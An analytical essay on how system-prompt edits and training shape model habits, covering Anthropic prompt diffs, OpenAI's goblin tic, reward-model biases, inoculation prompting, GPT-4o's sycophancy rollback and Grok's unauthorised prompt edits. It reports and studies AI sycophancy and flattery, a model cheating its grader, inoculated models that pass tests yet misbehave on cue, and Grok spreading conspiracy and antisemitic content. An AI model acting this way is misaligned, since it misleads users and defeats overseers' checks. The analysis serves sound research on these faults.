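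The legal explanation doesn't easily account for the October and November prompts for Opus 5, which have no such section, since a publisher could presumably object to lyrics from any Claude model. Anthropic may keep the equivalent rules for Opus 5 in an unpublished block, like the copyright rules in Claude 4's leaked search instructions. The same part of Fable 5.1's prompt also bans drawings of well-known characters. Willison suspects that Fable has become good enough at making pictures with code for copyright to matter, which would make this ban a response to a new ability more than to a bad habit.

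The export-control notice in Opus 5's prompt is a clearer example of an addition that is not a patch. According to the notice, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July. Opus 5 could not have learned these facts in training, since its reliable knowledge ends in May. Willison (2026) describes the notice as a way to prevent incorrect answers about the suspension. One clause does concern behaviour, as it instructs Claude not to deny that the suspension happened. But the notice was already in the launch prompt, before the public had used Opus 5, so Anthropic must have relied on internal tests, experience with older models or caution.

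Sometimes a prompt changes because the developer wants the product to work differently. Claude 3.7's prompt told the model to offer to search the web unless the need was extremely obvious, so asking permission was not misbehaviour. Claude 4's prompt told it to search immediately when a topic was time-sensitive. Breunig suggests that Anthropic had gained confidence in its search tool or, more likely in his view, that more people were using Claude to search. In Claude Code 2.0, Anthropic removed a tool for making several edits to a file at once, along with about 70 lines describing it.

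Deletions can also have more than one explanation. In a leaked copy of Fable 5's prompt, the search instructions recommend one tool call for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. In the Fable 5.1 version, the only guidance is to use as many as a good answer needs. Breunig thinks Claude may have followed the suggested numbers too closely instead of judging each question, but he also considers it possible that Anthropic trained the model more heavily on search. If the first explanation is right, the deletion shows that the instruction had become harmful, but not whether training had fixed an old fault.

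### Revisions to a model already in use

Most of these comparisons share a weakness, because a new release changes both the system prompt *s* and the weights *w*. A line that disappears between Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 may have been removed because the new weights made it unnecessary or because someone was revising the text, and comparing the two prompts doesn't show which.

Sometimes Anthropic revises a prompt without changing the model, so *s* changes and *w* doesn't. According to Willison, it updated the prompt for Opus 4 twice, and the prompt for Haiku 4.5, which dates from 15 October 2025, changed on 18 January 2026. If the model's name still refers to the same weights, a new line can't be a response to new weights, and a deleted line can't mean that training fixed the problem. The comparison still doesn't measure behaviour, and lawsuits or changes to the product can also explain a new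 line.

Between Opus 5's launch on 24 July and the revision of 30 October, its prompt gained a section on doses of children's medicines. The revised prompt for Opus 4.7 has the same section, word for word. Two different models probably didn't need an identical correction on the same day, so this looks like a company policy about a risky subject. The paragraph on plain writing, however, appears only in Opus 5's prompt. Its complaints are about em-dashes, sentences that build up to a reveal after a colon, and scare quotes around invented labels. These are so specific that somebody must have been reading a lot of Claude's prose. The model had been public for three months, so much of that prose probably came from ordinary use.

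A line found in only one model's prompt can still be policy. Four days before the US midterm elections, Opus 5's October prompt also gained a long passage on treating politicians and parties alike, while Opus 4.7's did not. Anthropic may have seen biased answers from Opus 5, or may have focused on a newer model that more people use. Ten days later it added guidance on helping people decide how to vote. The guidance tells Claude not to open with what it won't do and not to lecture, which reads very much like a reaction to answers that did both.

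Two lines about distressed users disappeared and came back. Opus 4.8's prompt has Claude avoid reflective listening (repeating a person's feelings back to them) where this would amplify negative emotions, and avoid safety assessment questions if it suspects a crisis. Opus 5 launched without either line. Up to that point, the record looks like Breunig's cycle, in which a new model no longer needs the old instructions. By 30 October, both lines were back in the prompt for the same model. Anthropic may have deleted them too early and learned this from real conversations, or may have wanted Opus 5 to match Opus 4.7, whose prompt has both. In either case, the July deletion was not proof that training had succeeded.

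### The deleted lines about reliance on Claude

The prompts for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 contain a paragraph meant to keep people from depending too much on Claude. Under it, Claude should never thank people merely for reaching out or ask them to keep talking, and should avoid repeating that it is willing to continue. Breunig noted that the paragraph is missing from Fable 5.1's prompt, and the same observation appears in Willison's automatic summary. The paragraph was already absent from Opus 5's prompt when that model launched in July.

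Breunig gives two possible reasons why Anthropic deleted the rules. In the best case, they made Claude end conversations abruptly when it shouldn't have. In the worst case, they reduced how much people used Claude, and Anthropic removed them to keep its customers. He says he would love to see the data, but Anthropic published none with these prompts and gave no reason for the deletion.

A third possible reason, based on the patch-then-train hypothesis, is that training had made the rules unnecessary. This is hard to reconcile with the October prompt for Opus 4.7, which also lacks the paragraph. Opus 4.7 is older than Opus 4.8, so the habit would have to be absent in Opus 4.7, present in Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and absent again in the two models after them. A decision covering several models at once is a simpler explanation. The rules might also have moved to an unpublished part of the prompt.

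The prompts for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 still say that when users are ready to end a conversation, Claude doesn't ask them to stay or try to get another reply. This counts somewhat against the commercial explanation, because a company that only wanted longer conversations would have good reason to delete that line as well. But the line applies only once the user has decided to leave, and the deleted paragraph covered everything before that point. The evidence does not show which of Breunig's explanations is right.

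### Bullet points and dense prose

Breunig calls Fable 5 and Opus 5 terrible writers that "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", by which he means that they pack short, curt points into dense paragraphs. He blames this new fault partly on a system prompt patch that discouraged bullet points without explaining why.

Fable 5's prompt allowed lists only if the user asked for them or if they were essential for clarity, and it required reports and explanations to be in prose. A model that tends to break its material into separate points could follow this rule by removing the bullets and line breaks, while leaving the points as disconnected as before.

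This opinion is untested, because Breunig did not compare answers written with and without the rule. The published prompts also don't match it well. Opus 5 is one of his two examples, but its launch prompt had a relaxed rule that allowed lists whenever they helped with clarity. Opus 4.8's prompt had the strict rule in almost the same words as Fable 5's, but he doesn't say that Opus 4.8 writes badly. Other versions of Opus 5's prompt, which Anthropic doesn't publish, may have kept the strict rule. The style could also come from training.

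Anthropic seems to have noticed the dense prose. In the paragraph on plain writing that it added to Opus 5's prompt, it tells the model to prefer short, direct sentences to "compressed or clever phrasing". This supports Breunig's description of how the model writes but weakens his explanation, because Opus 5's published prompt had never included the strict rule.

Fable 5.1's prompt relaxes the rule and drops the demand for prose in reports. It also adds an exception for friendly, personal or emotional conversations, where Claude is to use no formatting, and includes the explanation that formatting makes the tone more formal. Breunig welcomes the explanation and sees the exception as a sign that one prompt has to serve many different audiences. Someone could test whether the old rule caused the dense prose by giving Fable 5 the same questions through the API under the old rule, the new rule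 and no rule, and having readers rate the answers blind.

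## How training produces unwanted habits

Revisions to a prompt can suggest which habits a developer noticed in a model, but not where the habits came from. In April 2026 OpenAI published a detailed account of one, its models' habit of mentioning goblins, and traced it to the reward signal for a conversational style that few people used. Only OpenAI could see the underlying data, but other researchers have run controlled studies, mostly on small open models, of how rewards and example answers create habits.

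### From one personality to every answer

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI started investigating the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen it use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include those words. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. It doesn't give the starting rates, and if "goblin" was rare to begin with, 2.75 times as many mentions could still be very few.

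With GPT-5.4 the creatures became hard to ignore. Mother Jones (2026) collected examples from users, including the explanation that "ovens are filthy little goblins". A second internal analysis found that most of the goblins came from conversations in which the user had selected the "Nerdy" personality. That style produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so the number of mentions per response was far higher under Nerdy than elsewhere:

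$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.34} \approx 78$$

The factor of 78 could have arisen without a fault in training. The Nerdy prompt asks for playful language and tells the model to enjoy the strangeness of the world, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI therefore examined the rewards used in reinforcement learning. It used Codex to compare the model's answers to the same task with and without a goblin or gremlin, and the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, this signal tended to score answers with the creatures higher than other answers to the same problem.

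This explained the goblins under the Nerdy prompt but not the ones elsewhere, since OpenAI had applied the reward only when that prompt was present. The researchers then tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. As an invented example, if 400 in 10,000 Nerdy answers and 5 in 10,000 other answers mentioned a goblin at first, tripling both rates would bring them to 1,200 and 15. The second rate is still small, but it applies to nearly all of ChatGPT's traffic.

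OpenAI describes a loop that can strengthen such a habit. Playful answers earn a higher reward, and some of them contain a distinctive word. The model then uses that word more often in the answers it generates during training. Developers reuse some of these answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the model trained on them becomes even more likely to use the word.

When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5, it found many containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the Codex ban in full. The ban names exactly these six creatures and leaves out frogs, so whoever wrote it probably worked from the results of that search.

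### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

OpenAI measured the word counts, the share of mentions under Nerdy, the scores in the audit, and the parallel rise in answers with and without the prompt. It inferred that the reward caused the habit and that the habit then spread from Nerdy training to everything else, though it says only that the evidence "suggests" the spread. The loop through fine-tuning is a plausible mechanism, and the creatures in GPT-5.5's examples fit it, but OpenAI doesn't report the number of examples or how much they contributed.

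The audit result is also less precise than it looks, because OpenAI doesn't state how many datasets it checked or how much higher the scores were. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with outputs that mention creatures scoring higher in 16. If each dataset had been equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, those outputs would score higher in at least 16 of 21 a little over 1% of the time. That is fairly strong evidence of a bias if OpenAI chose the reward signal in advance, but weaker evidence if it picked the signal because it stood out among several.

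Events after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 give some further support. If Nerdy's users had moved to other styles and nothing else had changed, mentions of goblins should have fallen by about two-thirds, and OpenAI reports a drop for GPT-5.4 Thinking. But GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy setting, mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did outside Nerdy. There was no longer a Nerdy prompt to produce the habit, so by then it must have been in the weights.

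A more direct test would train two copies of a model that differ only in the Nerdy reward, or only in the fine-tuning examples with creatures, and count how often each copy mentions goblins. OpenAI does not report running such a test, and nobody outside the company has checked its account. The press reports repeat its figures, and Mother Jones adds that human evaluators had ranked the playful answers higher, which OpenAI's post does not say.

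### Why a model with a known fault still needed a patch

GPT-5.5 needed the ban because it had started training before anyone found the cause, so removing the reward and filtering out the creature words came too late. OpenAI remarks that Codex is, after all, "quite nerdy", which may be a joke or a guess that programming conversations resemble the ones in which the model learned the habit.

OpenAI's command for starting Codex without the ban removes whole lines, so it would also remove any unrelated instruction on the same line as the ban on goblins. But a programmer could still use it to run the same tasks with and without the ban and count how often Codex mentions creatures. OpenAI published no such comparison, so its account doesn't show how well the ban works.

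Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, correctly inferred the habit from the ban the day before OpenAI's explanation appeared. He reasoned that developers usually keep such prompts as short as possible, so the model would presumably mention goblins a lot without the ban. (Engadget reproduces his post.) The inference was easy in this case because the ban was so odd.

Mother Jones sees the episode as a sign that OpenAI has weak control over its models. It notes that OpenAI argues for less regulation while admitting that it is still learning how its models work. It also compares the goblins to Grok's unprompted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, but the comparison is loose, since xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised modification and OpenAI's problem came from a reward it used in training. OpenAI stresses that it found the fault and built new tools for auditing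 models in the process.

Both descriptions are accurate. The investigation traced the habit to a specific reward, which is a better explanation than most outsiders give for a model's habits. But OpenAI had measured the rise in November and did not find the cause until after GPT-5.5 had begun training. The company was also unusually lucky, because the word "goblin" is easy to search for. A slight increase in agreement with users would have been much harder to notice, count and filter out.

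### Overused words and human raters

The best-known verbal habit of language models is overusing words like "delve" and "intricate". Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether human feedback is responsible. They used two versions of Meta's small Llama 3.2 model, one from before post-training (Base) and one from after it (Instruct). They gave each version the first half of each of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, before such models were widely available, and had it continue the text.

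The Instruct version used "underscore" as a verb 124.9 times per million words, compared with 4.3 for Base. The rate for "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4, an increase of more than 8,000%, but that percentage is imprecise because Base used the word only once or twice in 2.3 million words. The evidence for the general pattern is stronger. Of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more than Base, 813 were also more common in its continuations than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

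This places the cause in post-training. Juzek and Ward think human feedback is the most plausible cause, because the other differences between the two versions, including supervised fine-tuning on instructions, are not known to cause word overuse. The goblin case gives some reason to doubt this, since OpenAI found the tic words in supervised fine-tuning data.

Juzek and Ward tested the link to human feedback. They had the Instruct model write hundreds of versions of the same abstracts, then picked 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had many favoured words and the other had few. They left out versions with the most notorious words, such as "delve", because readers may have turned against them. They recruited 400 raters, mostly from African countries, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. They excluded people who failed attention checks or answered too fast.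 In the remaining 4,039 ratings, people chose the version with more favoured words 52.4% of the time.

This preference may well be real, but Juzek and Ward's experiment doesn't establish it firmly, although they call it highly significant. Their main test treats the ratings as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, which gave an estimate of 0.524 with a *z* of 33.2. That *z* compares 52.4% with zero, but the relevant comparison is with 50%. The *z* implies a standard error of about 0.016, so the preference is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split, below the usual threshold of about 2.

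Even a real preference of 52 to 48 seems too small to make a model use a word dozens of times as often. A simplified calculation shows how training could amplify it. Reward models usually convert preferences into scores with the rule

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

so a preference of 52.4% corresponds to a difference in score of about 0.096. Training then raises the score while penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

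$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1, a common choice, the text with the favoured words becomes $e^{0.96} \approx 2.6$ times as likely relative to the other text. After four such rounds, each starting from the latest model, the factor is about 46. Real training doesn't reach the ideal result, and the preference would change as readers got tired of the words. The raters may already have been tired of "nuanced", because they chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained that word, compared with 54.5% when it didn't.

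The evidence is thinner for sentence patterns. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines the overuse of constructions like "not X but Y" and names human feedback as probably the decisive source, alongside the advertising copy and motivational posts in the original training text. It acknowledges that this is an extrapolation from research on words. Its own measurements compare human writing with text from models after post-training, so they can't show which stage of training causes the overuse.

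### What the scorers prefer

When a reward model (one trained to predict human ratings) or a language model acting as a judge scores the answers, the model being trained can exploit any mistaken preference in the scorer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models and three commercial language models for five such preferences: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

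The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, such as length, then rewrite them again without it, so that both versions had gone through the same process. They used these pairs to isolate the feature's effect, because high-scoring answers that are long may also be better. They did this for 100 questions per feature and asked three people to judge each pair. They then calculated how often a scorer favours the exaggerated version and how often it disagrees with the human majority.

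Reward models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of cases and the wordier version in 60.1%. People also liked lists, so the models disagreed with them about lists only around 15% of the time. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than 50% of the time. The average disagreement rate across all five features was 39.4%.

The reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, roughly half the time, but their choices differed from people's on many individual questions. The commercial models used as judges chose the flattering answer in about 75% to 85% of cases. A developer who replaces human raters with a language model could therefore end up with a more flattering product, even if neither the staff nor the raters want one.

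The reward models' training data partly explains this. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers contained a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models further on examples that marked the exaggerated version as worse, and the models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. So a developer can partly repair a faulty scorer before it affects a chat model, as OpenAI did when it removed its Nerdy reward.

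The study measured scorers but did not train a chatbot on their scores, so it shows that the incentive exists but not how strong the resulting habit would be. The flattery in its examples is also crude, with a user praised for an "insightful question" about exercise. A 2023 paper by Sharma and colleagues, cited in *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), had already discussed assistants that agree too readily with their users. Reward changes played a part in the GPT-4o episode two years later.

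### Habits learned from example answers

A model can learn an unwanted habit without being rewarded for it. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, a model from the research institute Ai2, which has released all of the model's training data. They looked for cases where the model does something reasonable in the wrong situation, and traced these behaviours to the training examples that had taught them.

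To trace a faulty answer to the training data, the researchers have a language model list features of every training question and answer, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code". They then pick the feature that makes the answer faulty, find the 1,000 most similar features among the training answers, and count which features the corresponding questions share. For example, Tülu 3 sometimes responds to very formally worded questions with unrequested code. In 831 of the 1,000 matches, the question used elaborate language. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single set of programming exercises, which unintentionally taught the model to treat the word as a request for code.

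Very few training examples can be enough to produce an unwanted habit. Only 220 of Tülu 3's roughly 940,000 training prompts teach it to name Ai2 as its developer, but its answers sometimes name Ai2 as the developer of other companies' models too.

These matches are correlations, but for one habit Murray and colleagues also changed the data and retrained the model. About 250 training examples teach the model to reject false claims in questions about inventions, such as "When did James Watt invent the aeroplane?" The finished model also denies the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When the researchers removed such examples, or added questions with true claims and normal answers, the model rejected fewer true claims but still rejected more than 90% of the false ones. This test, which the goblin account lacks, shows that a small group of examples can cause a habit.

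The researchers did not repeat the full reinforcement learning for these tests, and they found early signs that it can strengthen or weaken what fine-tuning has taught. Commercial models have similar faults. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Training examples like the ones about inventions may be the cause, but outsiders can't check because Anthropic's training data is not public.

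### Asking for the habit during training

If bad examples are hard to filter out of the training data, a developer can keep them and add an explicit request for the unwanted trait to their prompts. This technique is called inoculation prompting. When the model is later used without that request, it shows the trait less than it would have after ordinary training on the same answers.

In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals, and the model learned both habits. (Wichers and colleagues have a paper with the same main title.) They then trained it on the same answers with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." When that prompt was removed, the resulting model almost always answered in English but still often used capitals. A prompt about capitals had the reverse effect.

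Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole. This is plausible because, when the model gives the next token in an example a probability *p*, training pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*. Suppose the first Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 without the prompt and 0.95 with it. The prompt then reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.05, leaving little for training to change in the weights, because the prompt already makes Spanish likely.

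The prompt works only if it describes the unwanted trait. Tan and colleagues also trained models on insecure code, which can make a model behave maliciously in unrelated conversations. A prompt stating that the model's code often has subtle errors prevented most of this behaviour, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention errors did not.

Wichers and colleagues tested the technique on sycophancy. They trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on examples in which the user proposes a solution to a maths problem and the model praises it before working through the problem. The user is always right in these examples, so the model learns to agree with users and later confirms wrong solutions too. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the sycophancy. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective, which is a good reason not to rely on any single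 wording.

Most instructions to praise the user reduced the praise but not the false agreement. Inoculation seems to work mainly on the trait requested in the prompt, even when another trait appears in the same answers. Wichers and colleagues also found that prompts which produce more of the unwanted behaviour before training tend to inoculate better against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in the four cases where they could measure this.

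An inoculated model may still have the unwanted trait. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that such models can pass the usual tests and then misbehave when a prompt resembles the one from training, even if the new prompt is harmless or has the opposite meaning. The risk was lower but still present when the model learned from answers it had written itself. They note that Anthropic has used inoculation in reinforcement learning for its production models. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, got less encouraging results in an experiment on a small model. After ordinary reinforcement learning on programming problems, the model cheated the grader in 42% to 55% of its answers, depending on the system prompt. After training with an inoculation prompt, it still did so in 23% to 45%, with large differences between runs.

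### Why the Nerdy prompt did not keep the goblins in

OpenAI rewarded mentions of goblins only when the Nerdy prompt was present, which looks rather like an accidental inoculation. Goblins were 78 times as common with the prompt as without it, which suggests that the habit mostly stayed with the prompt, as inoculation would predict. But the two rates grew in the same proportion, and an inoculated habit should grow much less without its prompt. OpenAI doesn't explain this discrepancy, and any explanation from outside the company is conjecture.

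The wording of the prompt may be part of the explanation. The part OpenAI published asks for a playful, wise mentor and never mentions creatures. If inoculation covers only the behaviour a prompt describes, this prompt would have covered playfulness but not the goblins, so the model would still have learned to mention them, much as requests for praise failed to contain agreement. A prompt such as "You compare everything to goblins" might have worked better during training, although it would be unsuitable for the deployed product.

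An experiment by Zhao and colleagues makes this explanation less convincing on its own. They fine-tuned two small models to mention goblins under 15 different system prompts, then tested each resulting model under the other prompts. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B with the generic prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under others. With a prompt called Playful Mentor, which sounds close to OpenAI's Nerdy style, the habit was mostly limited to the training prompt, where the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than under the others. They argue that a generic prompt activates the model's default character, which influences its answers everywhere, while an unusual prompt activates a more separate one. Across four habits, the more a prompt's internal representation differed from the default, the less the habit spread to other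 prompts, with an average correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

By that reasoning, the Nerdy goblins should have been fairly well contained. But the measure of containment subtracts one percentage from another, so it would hardly register the leak that OpenAI found. With the invented rates used earlier, goblins rise from 4% to 12% under Nerdy and from 0.05% to 0.15% elsewhere. The rate outside Nerdy has tripled, yet the measure would show stronger containment because the gap has grown from about 4 points to about 12. Training may have multiplied the rate of goblins by the same factor everywhere, on top of whatever the Nerdy prompt adds.

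Reusing answers is probably the more important cause. If OpenAI put playful answers into the fine-tuning data without the Nerdy prompt, the model would have learned to mention goblins as part of its normal way of speaking, not only under that prompt. OpenAI doesn't state whether the examples kept their prompt. Zhao and colleagues tested a similar sequence, training first on goblins with no system prompt and then again under a specific one. The gap in goblin rate between that prompt and the others shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. This is partly unsurprising, because the model already talked about goblins under every prompt after the first stage, but the second stage also raised the rate about equally under all prompts.

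As a remedy, they also trained the model on ordinary answers that its original version had given without a system prompt, while it learned to mention goblins under the generic prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, the goblin rate under other prompts fell from 50.5% to 5.4%, and the rate under the training prompt stayed about the same. The experiment didn't use OpenAI's models, and it taught goblins through examples instead of rewards. Still, the result suggests that a developer could train a playful personality without changing how the model talks to everybody else.

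### Faults that no reward created

Some patches address problems that have little to do with taste or incentives. Letter counting is the classic example. A model may receive "strawberry" as two or three vocabulary entries, called tokens, which don't show their spelling. It has to rely on what it has learned about how each token is spelled, and then count the letters in a single step.

The line that once told Claude to number each letter changes the task by having the model write the letters out one by one. Each letter then normally becomes its own token in the answer, and the model can continue the count from the previous number. This patch gives the model a procedure that suits the way it processes text, unlike the goblin ban, which suppresses a behaviour. Training can teach the same procedure and also improve the model's knowledge of spelling. Removing the underlying cause would mean changing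 how the software splits text into tokens. The developer decides this before the first stage of training, so changing it just to fix letter counting would be very expensive.

Models don't know about recent events because their training text ends on some date. A newer model has a later cutoff, but by the time people use it, things have happened that it doesn't know about.

Training may well be at fault when a model denies what it doesn't know. Murray and colleagues quote a model that was asked whether it remembered an article of a Chinese law on veterans and called it a "fabricated jailbreak attempt". Examples that teach a model to reject false claims could plausibly make it reject true claims from after its cutoff too, because it often can't tell the two apart from its weights alone. Developers could reduce these denials with better-balanced examples, as Murray and colleagues did for the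 inventions, but the model would still need the prompt or a search to learn what happened after its cutoff.

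## What happened when prompts were changed in live products

Developers sometimes notice an unwanted behaviour only after release, and then edit the system prompt while people are using the product. Such an edit is a natural experiment because it changes one thing at a known time without a researcher arranging it. If the model's weights and the messages people send stay much the same, the edit is the likely cause of any sudden change in the answers. The evidence is stronger if the behaviour comes and goes as the developer adds and removes the new instruction, or if the answers don't change for programmers who call the same model through the API without the product's prompt.

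### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made the model much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI put the cause in training. It had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Its early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. To see how that can happen, suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 0.3 higher. With the primary signal alone, training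 favours candour. With half the weight on each, the flattering answer wins by 0.05. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.)

The tests before launch had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

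The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI edited the system prompt late that night, began restoring the previous model on Monday, and finished about 24 hours later. Willison (2025) compared the old and new prompts in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, using copies that Pliny had extracted. The edit replaced an instruction to try to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking" with one to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

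OpenAI said that the deleted sentence about the user's vibe was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for a lot longer. Earlier, an OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, had seemed to confirm that the sentence was to blame when he wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had since found an "antidote". Anyone who compares prompt versions could wrongly blame a deleted line, because a developer may remove a fairly harmless one while dealing with a fault in the weights.

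The quick rollback makes it hard to tell how well the new prompt worked. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, stressed at the time that OpenAI had changed the model as well as its prompt, so users saw answers from several combinations of model and prompt.

| Period in 2025 | Weights | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | previous | probably old |
| 25 April to late on 27 April | updated | old |
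| Late on 27 April until the rollback began | updated | new |
| About 24 hours from 28 April | a mixture | new |
| After the rollback | previous | not confirmed |

The effect of the edit is the difference between the second row and the third. The third row lasted less than a day, and part of that was Sunday night in the United States. After that, a growing share of users had the previous model again. If *f* is that share, the overall rate of flattering answers was

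$$r = f\, r_{\text{previous}} + (1 - f)\, r_{\text{updated, new prompt}}$$

Suppose the updated model flattered people in 40% of answers under the old prompt, the previous model did so in 15%, and someone measured 25% across all users on Monday evening. If half the users had been moved back to the previous model by then, the updated model's rate under the new prompt was 35%, so the edit had achieved little. If only a fifth had been moved back, the rate was 27.5%, so the edit had removed half of the gap between the two models. OpenAI has not published the overall rate for that evening or the share of users who had been moved back.

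OpenAI may not have a good measurement of how well the edit worked, since its deployment checks did not track sycophancy at the time. It wrote that it made the edit "to mitigate much of the negative impact quickly", which describes an aim and not a result. An A/B test, in which some users get the new prompt and others keep the old one over the same hours, would have measured the effect, but OpenAI reports none for this edit. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI promised to refine both its training techniques and its system prompts, so it evidently thought that prompts would still be useful after the emergency.

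### Two unauthorised edits to Grok

xAI's Grok had several prompt incidents in 2025, and outsiders could see more of them. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, wrote in a post he later deleted that the company deliberately didn't protect its system prompts, because users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, preserves the text.

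In February 2025, users on X found an instruction in Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Until then, Grok had named both men as leading sources of misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that Babuschkin confirmed the change and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't asked anyone for confirmation. He said xAI reversed the change once people pointed it out.

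In tests in April, Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). If the line had been the only cause, Grok should have gone back to its earlier answers. The Decoder suspects that xAI was also adjusting the model or its output probabilities. When someone asked for more openness about these other controls, Babuschkin replied "Good point". Grok also searches the web, so its answers may instead have changed because of what it found there.

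The second edit was much more conspicuous. Someone changed the prompt of the bot that answers posts on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, according to the company statement in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. The bot then began writing about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated posts, including questions about a picture of a dog and a baseball player's performance. When people complained, it apologised and then returned to the subject.

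xAI's statement, which IT-Online also quotes, says that the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated the company's internal policies. xAI restored the earlier prompt, and by 21 May Grok was answering questions about South Africa from mainstream academic sources.

No one counted the replies before and after the edit, but the evidence that the edit caused them is strong. The behaviour went from almost nonexistent to common within a day, and no change in users' questions could explain why a picture of a dog would prompt a reply about South Africa. Reporters at Gizmodo and CNBC reproduced the pattern independently, so the evidence does not depend on a few screenshots. X later appears to have deleted the replies, which makes a proper count impossible now.

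The wording of the line is less certain, because xAI has never released it. The only version comes from Grok's own output, according to which the prompt contained an instruction to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and to reflect this even in answers to unrelated questions. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* quotes this version and warns that Grok is not a reliable source. The wording fits the behaviour very well, but Grok had just been asked to explain such replies and could have made up an instruction that fits them.

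On 15 May Grok also questioned the death toll of the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests this could have been a side effect of the temporary prompt, which reportedly also included an instruction to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives". If so, the edit affected a subject its author may not have had in mind. xAI had not confirmed the connection when The Decoder updated its article.

xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, tightening its review of prompt changes, and promising a team to monitor Grok around the clock. Neowin called the publication a first for a frontier AI company, which overlooks Anthropic's older archive. But GitHub also records the date and exact wording of each edit, so outsiders could now match changes in the prompt to changes in behaviour, provided that xAI posted every prompt it used.

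### The antisemitic posts of July

xAI didn't post every prompt, and the omission matters for the most notorious Grok episode. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI added a line to the published prompt telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Another new instruction told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased. By the morning of 8 July, users were connecting these instructions with a more conservative Grok, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). By then the bot had also begun to praise Hitler and call itself "MechaHitler".

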